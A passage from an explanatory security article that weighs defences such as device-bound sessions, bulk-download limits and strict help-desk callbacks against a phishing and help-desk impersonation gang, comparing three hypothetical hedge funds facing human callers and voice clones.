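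A newer technique ties each session to one device, so a token copied to another machine does not work. Okta supports it for some applications. The technique should work well against software that steals tokens from an employee's computer, but it looks less useful against a relay page, because the attackers' machine performs the login and the session could end up tied to that machine.

Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works, but they don't keep out a gang that has registered its own login device, as UNC6671 does. Making employees log in daily therefore achieves little unless the fund also makes it hard to register a new device, for example by requiring the employee to confirm it with a hardware key she already has.

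Larsen and colleagues recommend software that detects when an employee types her company password into an unfamiliar site and then raises an alert or forces a password change. The attackers may already be logged in to her account by then, and the software won't help if she opens the page on a phone that the fund doesn't manage.

Limits on bulk access can greatly reduce the damage if they work automatically. In the theft of more than a million files, a rule that cut off the account after 1,000 would have saved at least 99.9% of them, while an alert that nobody read for an hour might have saved very few. The number of files is a more reliable trigger than the program name in the log, because attackers can falsify the name. They could also copy files slowly enough to look human, but that would give the fund more time to notice the new device. Even 1,000 files are enough for extortion if one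 of them lists investors' Social Security numbers.

Google bases this advice on intrusions it investigated, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Google doesn't seem to have published figures for how much each measure reduces losses.

### One call against three firms

Three hypothetical hedge funds differ only in how their staff log in and how their help desks handle resets. Staff at the first log in with codes. The second uses hardware keys and accepts no fallback, and its help desk calls employees back before replacing a key. The third uses the same keys, but its help desk asks only for an employee number and a manager's name.

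In a hypothetical attack, a gang wants to get into one analyst's account at each fund. It phones the analyst pretending to be the help desk and, if that fails, phones the help desk pretending to be the analyst. In one version, the gang hires a caller who speaks in her natural voice. In the other, it uses software that can copy any voice perfectly, so it sounds like a familiar IT colleague when it calls the analyst and like the analyst when it calls the help desk.

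| Fund | Human caller's own voice | Perfect clone |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | Gets in if the analyst believes the story | Gets in if she believes the story, which may be more likely |
| Hardware keys, strict help desk | Fails | Fails |
| Hardware keys, lax help desk | Gets in, unless someone there knows the analyst's voice | Gets in |

At the first fund, the clone only raises the gang's chance of success. Suppose it doubles each employee's chance of giving in from 10% to 20%, which is a generous assumption. If the gang tries ten employees, its chance of at least one success rises from 65% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That is a real difference, but even at 65% the fund was more likely than not to lose a login.

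At the second fund, the analyst may believe the caller and open the fake page, but her key won't sign a login there. When the gang rings the help desk with a copy of her voice, the staff hang up and dial the number in her file. The real analyst answers and says she hasn't asked for a new key. If the caller claims to have lost the phone as well, they ask that person to come to the office, where imitating the analyst's voice won't be enough.

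The third fund's keys also defeat the call to the analyst, so the outcome depends on the help desk. The gang has her employee number and her manager's name from earlier calls. If an outside contractor runs the help desk, nobody there knows how she sounds, and the hired caller gets the new key without any software. If the help desk is a small team that works near her, someone may notice that the hired caller doesn't sound like her. The hired caller then fails where a clone would succeed, and this is the only case here in which the voice alone decides the result. Calling the analyst back would stop both the hired caller and the clone. A speech detector would probably catch the clone, but it would let the hired caller through at the contractor's help desk.
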